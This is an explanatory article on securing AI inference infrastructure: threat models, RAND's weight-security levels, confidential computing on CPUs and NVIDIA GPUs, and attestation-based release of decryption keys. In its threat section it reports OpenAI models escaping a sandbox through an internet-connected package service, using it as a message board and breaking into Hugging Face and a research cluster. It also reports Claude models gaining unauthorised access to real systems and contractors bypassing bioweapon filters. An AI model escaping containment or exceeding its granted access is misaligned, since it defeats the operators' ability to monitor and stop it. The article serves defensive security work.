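# Secure AI infrastructure: how the security of inference hardware and serving systems supports AI safety

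## What an inference service is and what its security protects

An inference service is the hardware and software that runs a trained AI model and returns its outputs to users. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are inference services, and so are the programming interfaces (APIs) that other companies' software uses to send text to the same models. "Inference" means using a model, as distinct from training it.

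The trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets their values, and they are then stored in files that anyone with access can copy. The service loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and answers a request by combining them with numbers that represent the user's text. The developer may own this hardware or rent it from a cloud company, so up to three parties with different interests may depend on the same server: the developer who owns the weights, the user who owns the text, and the company that owns the hardware.

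Much of this is ordinary computer security. It matters for AI safety because developers build many of their safeguards into the service rather than the weights. They filter users' requests, watch for misuse, and can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. All of these safeguards depend on the developer controlling the machines that run the model.

### The path of a prompt

Suppose a lawyer pastes a confidential contract into a chat assistant and asks for a summary. The browser encrypts the text before it leaves the laptop, so someone tapping the line can see little more than the message's timing and size. The text stays protected until a machine at the other end decrypts it, and which machine does so depends on the design. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes two arrangements.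 In the simpler one, the provider's servers decrypt the request at the network entry and pass it inward, so the provider and anyone who has taken over those servers can read the contract. In the other, the text stays encrypted until it reaches a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot read. The lawyer's example assumes the simpler arrangement.

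Safety filters come next. These are often smaller models that check a request for signs of harmful use, such as weapons work, and block it or flag it for review. Filters need unencrypted text, so the contract is unencrypted here too, and the engineers who run the filters could access it. Some services run the filters alongside the main model instead of before it. Either way, the filters are separate programs, so a request that arrives by a route without them reaches the same model unfiltered.

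A scheduler then decides which machine will do the work. GPUs are most efficient when they process many requests at once, so the scheduler groups the lawyer's request with other customers' requests. By this point the software has split the text into tokens, which are word fragments represented by numbers. These numbers don't hide the text, because in most systems the table that converts them back into words isn't secret. Administrators of the serving software can read the queue, and only that software keeps customers' text separate.

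The request now arrives at the CPU host, the server whose ordinary processor runs the operating system and sends work to the GPUs. In a cloud, a hypervisor runs beneath the operating system and divides one physical machine among several customers. The host also fetches the encrypted weights from storage, obtains the key, decrypts the weights and copies them to the GPU. On a standard server, the operating system's core and the hypervisor can read all of the host's memory, and so can their administrators, whether they work for the developer or the cloud company.

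GPU memory holds the weights in usable form while the service is running. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, this is hard to avoid because the multiplications need the actual values, and homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating on data that stays encrypted, is still too slow for the largest models. They put those models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, so operators spread one model over many GPUs, and the intermediate results of the lawyer's request travel over the cables between them. The host's administrators may be able to read GPU memory, and so may anyone who can turn on the GPU's debugging features, such as memory dumps.

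While the model processes the contract, it computes intermediate values for every token and stores them in the KV cache. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole contract again for each new word of the summary. Someone who has both the cache and the weights may be able to reconstruct the text from these values. Many services keep the cache for a while after the request ends, sometimes in the host's memory or on disk, so that follow-up questions take less computation.

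The model generates the summary one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. The reply passes through the host, often through another filter, and back to the entry server, which encrypts it for the lawyer's browser. Every machine on the way back handles the reply in readable form. The user can read it too, so an attacker who collects enough answers can train an imitation of the model without breaking into a server.

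Finally, the service may write the request and reply to logs, for billing, debugging or detecting abuse. The copy in GPU memory may last minutes, but a log can last months, on storage that more employees and software can access. For someone who wants the contract, the log may well be the easiest target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat users' ability to verify whether a service saves or logs their data as an optional feature. Without it, users have to trust what the model owner tells them.

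Besides this path, cloud systems have a second way in through the control plane, the set of administrative interfaces that staff use to shut services down, duplicate them or change their security settings. Someone with those rights may not need to read any memory, since starting a second copy of the service with different settings could be enough.

### Four things to protect

Security engineers commonly speak of three properties. Confidentiality means only authorised parties can read something, integrity means nobody can alter it without authorisation, and availability means it works when authorised people need it. In an inference service, confidentiality applies to the weights and user data, integrity applies above all to the computation, and availability matters most for the systems the operator uses to monitor and stop the model.

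The weights need protection because a thief could use them to run the model outside the developer's control. According to RAND (2024), a US research organisation, someone who has stolen the weights needs only two other things to run the model "without restrictions or monitoring". The first is computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. The second is the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its calculations, which a thief might infer from the weights. The filters on the lawyer's path stay on the developer's servers. The developer can close an account or repair a filter, but neither affects a stolen copy, and whoever holds that copy can also retrain it to stop it refusing requests. Anthropic (2026) reflects this risk in a policy framework proposed that June, which classes both the theft and the malicious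 modification of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

User data is less directly connected to safety. A leak harms the people whose text is exposed, and prompts can contain passwords, source code or business plans that help with a further break-in. The operator could misuse this data but also has to check it for dangerous requests. Encryption that keeps the operator from reading user data protects a lawyer's text, but it also hides requests for help with a pathogen.

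Integrity of the computation means that the intended model, with the intended instructions and filters, processed the request the user sent, and that nobody altered the answer. Safety testing depends on this because a test result applies only to the system that was tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test for the tendency to attack infrastructure. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production instructions and surrounding software. An attacker who altered the text and software around a model could therefore make a reassuring test result worthless without changing the model's weights.

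The same incident shows the value of being able to monitor and stop a model. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. Once staff understood what was happening, they stopped the runs and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. Both steps work only if the operator still holds the administrative controls and knows where every copy is. They also interrupt the service, so an operator who puts uninterrupted service first has a reason to hesitate.

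### Who might attack

Most outsiders seem to want free use of a model more than the model itself. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) describes unknown groups who asked servers some 27,000 times how many states the United States has, to find ones that answer without a login. The replies also help to tell one model from another. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, cites Google researchers who found access to commercial models on underground markets at discounts of up to 97%. Other groups, some with state links, break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there at the victim's expense. These thefts don't take the weights, but they let people the operator never approved use a capable model.

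A fellow tenant is a customer whose work shares machines with other customers' work. Tenants can attack more easily than outsiders because they may run code or send requests on the same hardware. A flaw in the software that separates customers could expose another tenant's prompts or even weights.

A cloud operator's engineers administer the hypervisor that all of its tenants rely on, and its technicians have physical access to the machines. A developer may trust the company and still worry about a bribed employee or a hacker with an employee's password. Pattern Labs and Anthropic design for a stricter case, in which three parties each treat the other two as potential attackers.

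Insiders on the developer's side don't need to break in. RAND's experts disagreed about much else but largely agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Insiders include contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they could access included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, running without the filters that block dangerous biology. They took no weights, so the case shows that a safeguard can be missing even while the weights stay secret.

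States can combine all of these routes by paying insiders, tampering with equipment before delivery, and stockpiling software flaws that nobody else has discovered. RAND points out that such an attacker spends far less on one more operation than on building the capability, so estimates of what it would cost to break into a system tend to overstate how secure it is.

The last attacker is the model itself. In OpenAI's incident, models ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), many of them without internet access. The sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. The models found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through this service. They also used the service as a message board to share discoveries, and by 19 July they had administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The incident shows that a model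 can attack the infrastructure around it from inside, over connections that the operator deliberately left open. No customer data was involved, and the models were running with reduced safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how a public chat service would behave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) records three cases in which Claude models, also without their usual cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real systems because a test environment was misconfigured. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

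### How much security: RAND's five levels

No service can stop every attacker, so developers need a way to state which ones they mean to stop. RAND's scale is now the common way to do this. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to armed break-ins, and rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it counters. Each level also includes the countermeasures from all lower levels.

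| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights on servers only, keys in a key management system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
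| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount over 100 a year | Hardware isolation of weights in use, hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

The experts agreed strongly on SL1 and SL2 but less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore informed judgements that nobody has tested against the attackers they name. The scale covers only the theft of weights. RAND set aside integrity, availability and the misuse of legitimate access, so the lawyer could not conclude from a high rating that the contract is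 private, nor could a regulator conclude that the filters are on. The definitions also include only people and organisations as attackers, and not a model already running inside the system.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, stood at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If that is right, their defences might stop a criminal gang but are not built to stop a capable state. Anthropic responded that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Detailed guidance for reaching SL3 already exists. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks the level into 262 controls, which RAND's researchers think an organisation can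 introduce within six to 12 months. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that proven technologies suffice to build an SL5 facility if its connectivity is limited and its software is fixed.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) proposed six measures. The most technical was trusted computing for AI chips, in which GPUs can prove their identity and weights stay encrypted until they are on an authorised GPU. Another was to run sensitive workloads cut off from the internet and firmly isolated from other tenants and the cloud company's own engineers. A third was stricter physical security at data centres, perhaps including remote switches to isolate a site or wipe its data. The remaining three were audits specific to AI, the use of AI in cyber defence, and redundancy backed by continuing research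 into how the other controls fail. Confidential computing on GPUs was then just reaching the market, and OpenAI wrote that its success was "far from given". OpenAI had human adversaries in mind, but the package service that its own models exploited in 2026 was the kind of internet link that the isolation measure was meant to remove. In a later, undated statement for partner governments, OpenAI refers to the 2024 page and lists "hardware-backed security" among its protections, but does not specify which of the six measures it has put in place.

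## How CPUs and GPUs isolate a running model

Confidential computing prevents a server's administrators from reading users' data or the model's weights, even though they still manage the machine. It protects data while a processor is working on it, which disk and network encryption don't do. Running a large model this way requires a CPU that can isolate a virtual machine from its host and a GPU that can join the isolated area.

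### Confidential virtual machines

A virtual machine (VM) is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. Cloud companies commonly rent out servers as VMs. Ordinarily, the hypervisor, which is the software that manages VMs, assigns each VM its memory and can read that memory. A confidential VM runs the same programs, but the processor prevents the hypervisor from reading the VM's memory. Intel provides this through Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD through Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). A variant of SEV called SEV-SNP also guards against tampering with memory.

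*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the processor encrypts a confidential VM's memory. Each VM has its own temporary encryption key. The memory controller, the part of the processor chip that exchanges data with the memory chips, contains an engine that encrypts whatever the VM writes to its private memory and decrypts whatever it reads back. The engine uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common cipher. Programs run unchanged, and a technician who taps the wires between the processor and the memory chips sees only ciphertext.

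Encryption alone wouldn't keep the hypervisor out, because the hypervisor runs on the same processor and its requests go through the same controller. The processor therefore also checks which software is making each request. Each page of private memory belongs to one VM, and nothing outside that VM can use the page unless the VM marks it as shared. According to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the keys are stored in slots that the hypervisor can't reach. The keys last only as long as the VM does.

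This design assumes an attacker who controls the host's boot firmware, operating system, hypervisor and attached devices. It doesn't guarantee availability, because the hypervisor still decides when the VM runs and can shut it down. A hostile cloud company could therefore interrupt the service, but an operator who needs to stop a dangerous model can also shut down its VM.

The protection also applies only against attackers outside the VM. Inside it, the operating system and the serving software handle readable data, and a flaw in either is about as useful to an attacker as it would be on an ordinary server. The protection also doesn't shield the VM's data from code that a model writes and runs inside the VM. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers that found security flaws in SEV-SNP or TDX themselves, and many of these flaws required firmware updates.

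### Why the GPU needs its own protection

A confidential VM treats every attached device as untrusted. This causes few problems for disks and network cards, because they can store or send ciphertext without the key. The VM encrypts data in its private memory and copies the ciphertext into shared memory. The device then reads it by direct memory access (DMA), which lets hardware read and write memory without going through the processor.

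A GPU can't work that way, because it needs the weights and the lawyer's tokens in readable form. An ordinary GPU exposes them in two places. The first is PCI Express (PCIe), the link between the processor and the GPU, which an attacker with physical access can tap. Gu and colleagues note that earlier researchers had reconstructed deep learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe traffic. The second is a set of address windows through which the host controls the GPU. Administrators can use them to read and change the GPU's memory and its control registers, which hold its settings. A confidential VM with an ordinary GPU would thus protect the contract only until it reached the GPU, where most of the computation happens.

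NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU of the Hopper generation, was the first GPU to support confidential computing. To protect computation, its engineers adapted a technique from film copy protection, in which a GPU decrypts a film into a region of memory whose contents only the display hardware can output. The confidential mode needs a confidential VM on a suitable Intel or AMD processor, and NVIDIA's driver, the software that operates the GPU, must run inside that VM.

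### NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode, step by step

The host turns on the GPU's confidential computing mode, even though the host is the suspected attacker. NVIDIA GPUs store the setting and apply it at the next reset. A host that left the mode off wouldn't gain much, because the VM can check the GPU's state through attestation, a signed hardware report, before sending it any secrets.

**Secure boot.** After the reset, the GPU starts three processors in turn, each of which must run firmware signed by NVIDIA. The Foundation Security Processor starts first, and its read-only start-up code checks its firmware. On some boards, a separate Microchip controller also checks this firmware. The GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU, starts next. The driver places its firmware in unprotected memory, where the host could alter it, so the Foundation Security Processor copies a small loader program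 and verifies its signature. The loader then verifies the main program before starting it. The third processor, SEC2, which NVIDIA designed for confidential computing, starts last.

A valid signature shows that NVIDIA released the firmware, but the firmware may still have flaws, and outsiders can't inspect most of it. It is also unclear which processor sets up the confidential mode. Gu and colleagues found an NVIDIA talk that attributes this to the Foundation Security Processor, while NVIDIA's patents attribute it to SEC2. They consider the difference harmless, since both processors are inside the trusted area.

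**Session keys.** The driver and the GPU System Processor now need to agree on a shared secret over a connection that the host can watch, so they use a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In the textbook version, one side picks a private number *a* and sends *g^a*, and the other picks *b* and sends *g^b*, both computed modulo a large prime. Each side can then compute *g^(ab)*, but an eavesdropper who saw both messages can't feasibly do so. The exchange alone doesn't prove that a genuine GPU is at the other end, so attestation is needed for that too.

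On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from this secret. Six protect traffic with the GPU System Processor and six protect traffic to SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, the units that move data in and out of GPU memory. Each engine has four keys, one for each direction of the operating system's traffic and one for each direction of applications' traffic.

The GPU's firmware sets up a hardware firewall before it enables the PCIe link, so the host can no longer inspect the GPU directly by the time they exchange keys. The firewall hides most control registers and blocks the host from the protected part of GPU memory. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU also disables its debugging port, and the server's management controller, a separate small computer for remote maintenance, can read only the card's general health. The GPU turns off its performance counters too, because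 they could reveal what it is computing. A developer mode turns the counters back on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

Most of the GPU's memory becomes what NVIDIA calls the compute protected region. Inside it, the weights, the KV cache and the lawyer's tokens are unencrypted, and the GPU calculates at its normal speed. Once a computing unit has accessed the protected region, the hardware stops it from using any memory outside the region and raises an error if it tries. Only the copy engines can move computed data out, and they encrypt it as they do. A faulty or malicious program on the computing units therefore can't write the contract directly to memory the host can read.

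**Encrypted staging buffers.** The confidential VM and the GPU exchange data through staging buffers, also called bounce buffers, in shared memory that the host can see. They need these buffers because the GPU can't read the VM's private memory and the VM can't write directly into the GPU's protected region. For the lawyer's request, the driver encrypts the tokens inside the VM and puts the ciphertext in a buffer. A copy engine fetches it over PCIe, decrypts it and stores the tokens in the protected region. The weights take the same route when the service starts, and the model's answer takes it in reverse. The extra copying and encryption reduce speed somewhat.

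The cipher mode, AES-GCM, encrypts each message and attaches an authentication tag, which the receiver recomputes to detect any change. It also uses a 96-bit number that increases with every message. Both sides keep their own count, so if the host records an old message and sends it again, the receiver is already using a later number and the check fails. The same number must never be used twice with the same key, so the software has to replace each key before a number repeats. In August 2025, release notes from NVIDIA (2025) still listed modes without automatic key replacement, including one that required users to restart the VM to get new keys.

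**Memory scrubbing.** The contract has to be erased from GPU memory when the work is done. When software frees memory during operation, the driver writes commands to overwrite it and signs them with a key reserved for this purpose. SEC2 checks the signature and fills the memory with zeros in chunks. It then flushes the GPU's caches, which could still hold copies. The wipe is more thorough when a customer leaves. The host resets the GPU, and the firmware clears its memory and internal state before anyone else can use it. The firmware repeats this at every start, so a host can't avoid the wipe by cutting the power.

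### What researchers found when they looked inside

Much of this description comes from the company that sells the product. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University tried to check it independently and presented their results at MLSys 2026. Their server had two AMD EPYC 9634 processors with SEV-SNP and eight 80 GB H100s. The machine didn't yet support several confidential GPUs in one VM, so they attached one GPU to each of two confidential VMs, which ran NVIDIA driver versions 550 and 570. They modified NVIDIA's published source code for its operating-system drivers to record what passed between the VM and the GPU. For closed-source components, they substituted encryption libraries modified to log each use of a key. They also inspected shared memory from the hypervisor, as an attacker would.

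Gu and colleagues first tested the firewall. A program on the host read the H100's entire 16 MB window of control registers four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error code. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned an error. That left 1,042 fields with non-zero values, down from roughly 333,000. NVIDIA hasn't published what most registers do, so nobody outside the company can say whether the remaining 1,042 are harmless. The researchers ask NVIDIA to explain them. The scan didn't test which registers the host could write to.

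They then followed six routes by which data travels between the VM and the GPU.

| Route | What it carries | What the host can see or alter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver commands | Instructions to the GPU System Processor and its replies | Message headers and queue positions |
| Driver memory transfers | Small blocks of 8 to 4,096 bytes | How long each transfer takes |
| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | A pointer that moves at each fault |
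| Unified memory | Memory management tasks, such as moving pages between the VM and the GPU | Queue positions and progress signals in the set-up channel |
| Scrubbing | Commands to wipe memory | The commands themselves, and the signals that report completion |
| CUDA | Weights, user data and the programs that run on the GPU | Unknown |

On the first five routes, the researchers report no case where the host could read users' data or the weights. The leaks they found concern metadata, timing and control signals.

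The driver commands leak the most metadata. NVIDIA encrypts the content of each command but leaves the header readable, along with a table of where all the messages are. An attacker can find this table by scanning memory for a page that begins with its own address. From the headers, the attacker can then see when commands pass and often infer the type of a command long enough to fill several slots. The host can also change the markers that track which message each side should read next. That could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, although the attacker can't forge a command's content without the key.

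Timing reveals less, but an observer can use it to tell large transfers from small ones. Of 4,394 driver transfers recorded over the life of one VM, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or fewer. The experiment timed only the driver's own transfers, not bulk data such as weights, which goes through the copy engines. The fault pointer seems even less useful, because faults are rare.

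The risk from the unprotected control signals is harder to judge. In unified memory, which lets the processor and the GPU share one set of addresses, the host might redirect SEC2 to a list of commands that the host wrote, but SEC2 should reject the list because it lacks a valid signature. In scrubbing, which wipes memory, the commands are signed but the completion signals are not, apparently because SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it. A host could perhaps forge a completion signal so that the driver treats a wipe as finished before it is. The researchers didn't carry out such an attack, and the full wipe at reset should still clear the memory before the next customer uses the GPU.

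The largest gap is in the last row, which covers CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs. CUDA carries the weights and the prompts, and its main components are closed source. Gu and colleagues could see which keys CUDA requested, and these fit the design NVIDIA describes, but they couldn't follow the data. They call their account of how CUDA must protect the data "reasoned speculation". The study therefore supports a fairly favourable view of the routes they could inspect, but a developer still has to rely on NVIDIA's claims about CUDA, the most important route.

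They reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata and evening out the timing. Some details may have changed since. Even during the study, newer drivers introduced separate keys for scrubbing, which had shared a key with other tasks in older drivers.

### From one GPU to a rack: Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

The study used one GPU, but a leading model needs many. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, less than a third of the two terabytes that a trillion parameters take up. The GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, and through switches in the server.

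On Hopper, NVIDIA left NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. Its multi-GPU option, Protected PCIe, assigns eight GPUs and four switches to one confidential VM and encrypts only the traffic between the VM and the GPUs. NVIDIA also extended attestation to cover the switches as well as the GPUs. The host's software has no obvious way to read the NVLink traffic, since the VM controls everything attached to the links. Someone who could tap the links or switches might still read or change the traffic, so the protection depends partly on who has physical access to the server.

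Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption hardware in NVLink. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* says it runs at close to the link's full speed. Software support came later. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper of August 2025 described confidential VMs with up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypted links, but that month's release notes still allowed only one GPU per VM and called the limit temporary. A user in the forum thread later confirmed that eight B200s, a Blackwell data-centre model, worked with full encryption under driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists the eight-GPU configuration as supported on servers with B200 or B300 GPUs.

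Blackwell's designers also planned to eliminate the staging buffers. Under the Trusted I/O standards, the VM would first verify the GPU and then let it read private memory directly, while hardware encrypts the PCIe link. That would speed up transfers, and programmers would no longer have to decide which data to encrypt, which is a source of mistakes. The processor must also support Trusted I/O, through Intel's TDX Connect or AMD's SEV-TIO, and so must any PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU. Progress has been slow. According to Gu and colleagues, driver 590 still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, in February 2026.

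Blackwell was also the first generation that NVIDIA sold as a single system filling a rack, the NVL72. The CPUs in that rack, NVIDIA's own Grace chips, don't support confidential computing, according to an NVIDIA comparison table. Developers who wanted confidential VMs with Blackwell therefore had to use smaller servers with Intel or AMD CPUs.

Rubin, announced in January 2026, closes this gap with a new processor called Vera, which supports confidential computing. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, and a current NVIDIA product page presents the 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them as a single security domain. At 288 GB per GPU, the rack has about 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory, enough for several of today's largest models if each has a few trillion parameters. Nearly all of this is too new to have been studied closely.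 Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026) reported that the system was entering volume production, with customer deliveries due in the autumn. Gu and colleagues' measurements cover only the H100.

When a model doesn't fit in one protected system, the servers running it must also exchange data. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, confidential mode did not support GPUDirect RDMA, a common method that lets a network card read GPU memory without involving the CPU. The data must instead pass through the VM, which can encrypt it before it reaches the network.

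### Whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted

A confidential VM's memory chips hold encrypted data, but the H100 GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is unencrypted. NVIDIA leaves it that way because the HBM shares a package with the GPU chip, and the company considers memory in that position safe from "everyday physical attack tools". Gu and colleagues agree that attackers would struggle to open the package and probe inside, and would probably destroy the chip. The protection's stated scope excludes such attacks.

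Descriptions of the newer generations are less consistent. NVIDIA's product page says that confidential computing "encrypts and protects data during execution", which could suggest encrypted GPU memory, and VentureBeat reports that the Rubin rack encrypts every bus. NVIDIA's technical documents are narrower. The August 2025 release notes mention encrypted memory traffic for one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the GPU package and therefore easier to tap. The notes also cover the B200 but don't mention encrypted memory traffic for it, and the white paper doesn't mention HBM encryption either.

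The B200 probably follows the H100, with its memory in the package and protected by the firewall and the packaging. NVIDIA hasn't said so outright, and for Rubin it publicly promises to "protect" GPU memory without specifying how. A developer who writes a safety argument for these chips shouldn't claim that the weights are encrypted while the model runs, and on the H100 they certainly aren't.

### Ordinary accelerators behind a protected CPU

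Many AI chips have no confidential mode. A developer can still attach one to a confidential VM, which protects part of the service. The VM can hold the decryption keys, run the safety filters and keep users' text from the host until the accelerator needs it. But an ordinary accelerator has no key to decrypt a staging buffer, so the VM must put the weights and tokens into shared memory unencrypted. The host can then copy them from the buffer or from the accelerator's memory. Such a chip also can't produce a signed report of its firmware, so the VM can't check whether someone has altered the firmware.

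Researchers looked for better solutions before NVIDIA offered one, and Gu and colleagues review several. Graviton, a 2018 proposal, changed the part of the GPU that processes commands, but its designers could only test it in emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is closed. HIX, from 2019, changed the connection between the CPU and GPU, but doesn't protect against physical attacks on PCIe or GPU memory. SAGE and Honeycomb leave the hardware unchanged. SAGE uses a protected program on the CPU to check the code running on the GPU, and Honeycomb analyses GPU programs for forbidden behaviour before they start.

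A simpler option is for the operator to control the host by reserving the whole machine for one developer, removing administrators' logins and locking the server room. This works with any accelerator, avoids the slowdown from encrypted transfers and doesn't depend on NVIDIA's closed firmware to separate the host from the GPU. It may be enough for a developer who owns the data centre. A developer who rents has to trust the cloud company instead of a hardware barrier, and a bribed employee could bypass the controls without leaving any trace in an attestation report.

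NVIDIA has since combined the two approaches. On 21 October 2026 it introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of leading models run them on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). "Bare metal" means the customer's software runs directly on the machine, without the cloud company's hypervisor. The developer operates and verifies the environment, and hardware isolation and attestation are meant to keep the infrastructure provider out. Because the developer's own administrators run the whole machine, this option does little to protect against insiders at the developer.

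## Attestation and the release of decryption keys

A developer can store encrypted weights in a rented data centre without trusting its operators, as long as the decryption key goes only to approved software in a genuine TEE. Attestation lets the key's owner check this remotely. The processor signs a report of the software it has loaded. A key management service (KMS), which holds keys and releases or uses them under set rules, checks the report before releasing the key.

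### From start-up to a signed report

Attestation starts with the processor measuring the software, which means computing a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the input. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes a system that runs AI features such as message summaries on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and on NVIDIA H100s. When a confidential VM starts, a security processor inside the AMD chip produces the launch digest by hashing the VM's firmware, its Linux kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small initial file system.

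The launch digest doesn't directly cover everything the VM will run, so each layer checks the next. The initial file system contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against it. The main file system includes a program called the attestation agent, which checks the application software that the VM loads later. If an attacker alters the application, it fails the agent's check. Altering the agent changes the hash of the main file system. To hide that, the attacker would have to edit the expected hash in the initial file system, which changes the launch digest.

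The security processor puts the launch digest, firmware versions and the VM's security settings into an attestation report. The report also has a field that software inside the VM can fill. For each connection, Meta's agent generates a new public and private key pair and puts a hash of the public key in this field. The agent also includes a nonce, a random number from the client, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The security processor then signs the report.

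A verifier, such as a KMS or a user's phone, has to check that the signature came from a real AMD chip. Each chip derives its signing key from a unique secret and its firmware versions. AMD signs a certificate for that key with an intermediate key, and one for the intermediate key with its root key. The verifier needs only the root key in advance to check both certificates. Because the signing key depends on the firmware versions, a chip with old firmware can't produce the signature of an updated one.

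The signature shows only that the report is genuine. To decide whether the software is acceptable, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of approved versions. It also checks the nonce, the minimum firmware version and the security settings.

### The GPU's report

The GPU measures its own firmware and configuration as it starts, and signs a separate report. Meta fetches the reference values from an NVIDIA service in advance, and the host passes them to the VM at start-up. Since the host is untrusted, the VM must be able to verify that the values came from NVIDIA. The VM then requests the GPU's report, validates it and compares the measurements with the reference values. Meta also restricts the GPU's firmware and any NVLink switches to the versions it uses in its data centres. If a check fails, the VM shuts down.

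Meta's list of the client's checks includes the CPU report but not the GPU report. The client relies on the CPU report to show that the VM contains software that won't start with an unverified GPU. This is simpler for the client, but a mistake in the VM's GPU check would affect every client at once.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe an arrangement in which the KMS checks the accelerator's report and sends the key straight to the accelerator. The CPU then only passes on ciphertext and needs no TEE. In NVIDIA's H100 mode, by contrast, the driver in the confidential VM handles readable data before encrypting it for the GPU, so a developer who uses H100s has to trust both the CPU and the GPU.

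### How the key reaches the weights

In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, ordinary programs on the host, outside the TEE, fetch the encrypted weights and relay messages, while a program inside the TEE, called the loader, decrypts the weights and runs the model. The loader can communicate only through a predefined channel to the host. Its code isn't secret and must not contain secrets, because anyone with the file could extract them. The same loader can serve many models, so it doesn't need to change often.

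The design commonly uses two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays in the KMS, encrypts the data key. The developer can then store the encrypted data key next to the weights. The release works as follows:

1. The loader opens an encrypted connection to the KMS through the host.
2. It generates a one-time key pair and obtains an attestation report that contains the public key.
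3. It sends the report and the encrypted data key to the KMS.
4. The KMS checks the signature, the certificates and the measurements. If they pass, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the one-time public key and sends it back.
5. The loader recovers the data key with its one-time private key, and uses it to decrypt the weights inside the TEE.

The host carries all these messages but can't read the data key. If it replaced the loader's public key with its own, the signature on the report would no longer match.

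The size of the weights also complicates encryption. AES-GCM, the cipher mode that protects transfers to the GPU, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one message. Two terabytes of weights would take at least 30 messages, each with its own nonce (a number used only once). Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that developers who use one key to encrypt several models, or the same model repeatedly, may exceed a cipher's safe limits.

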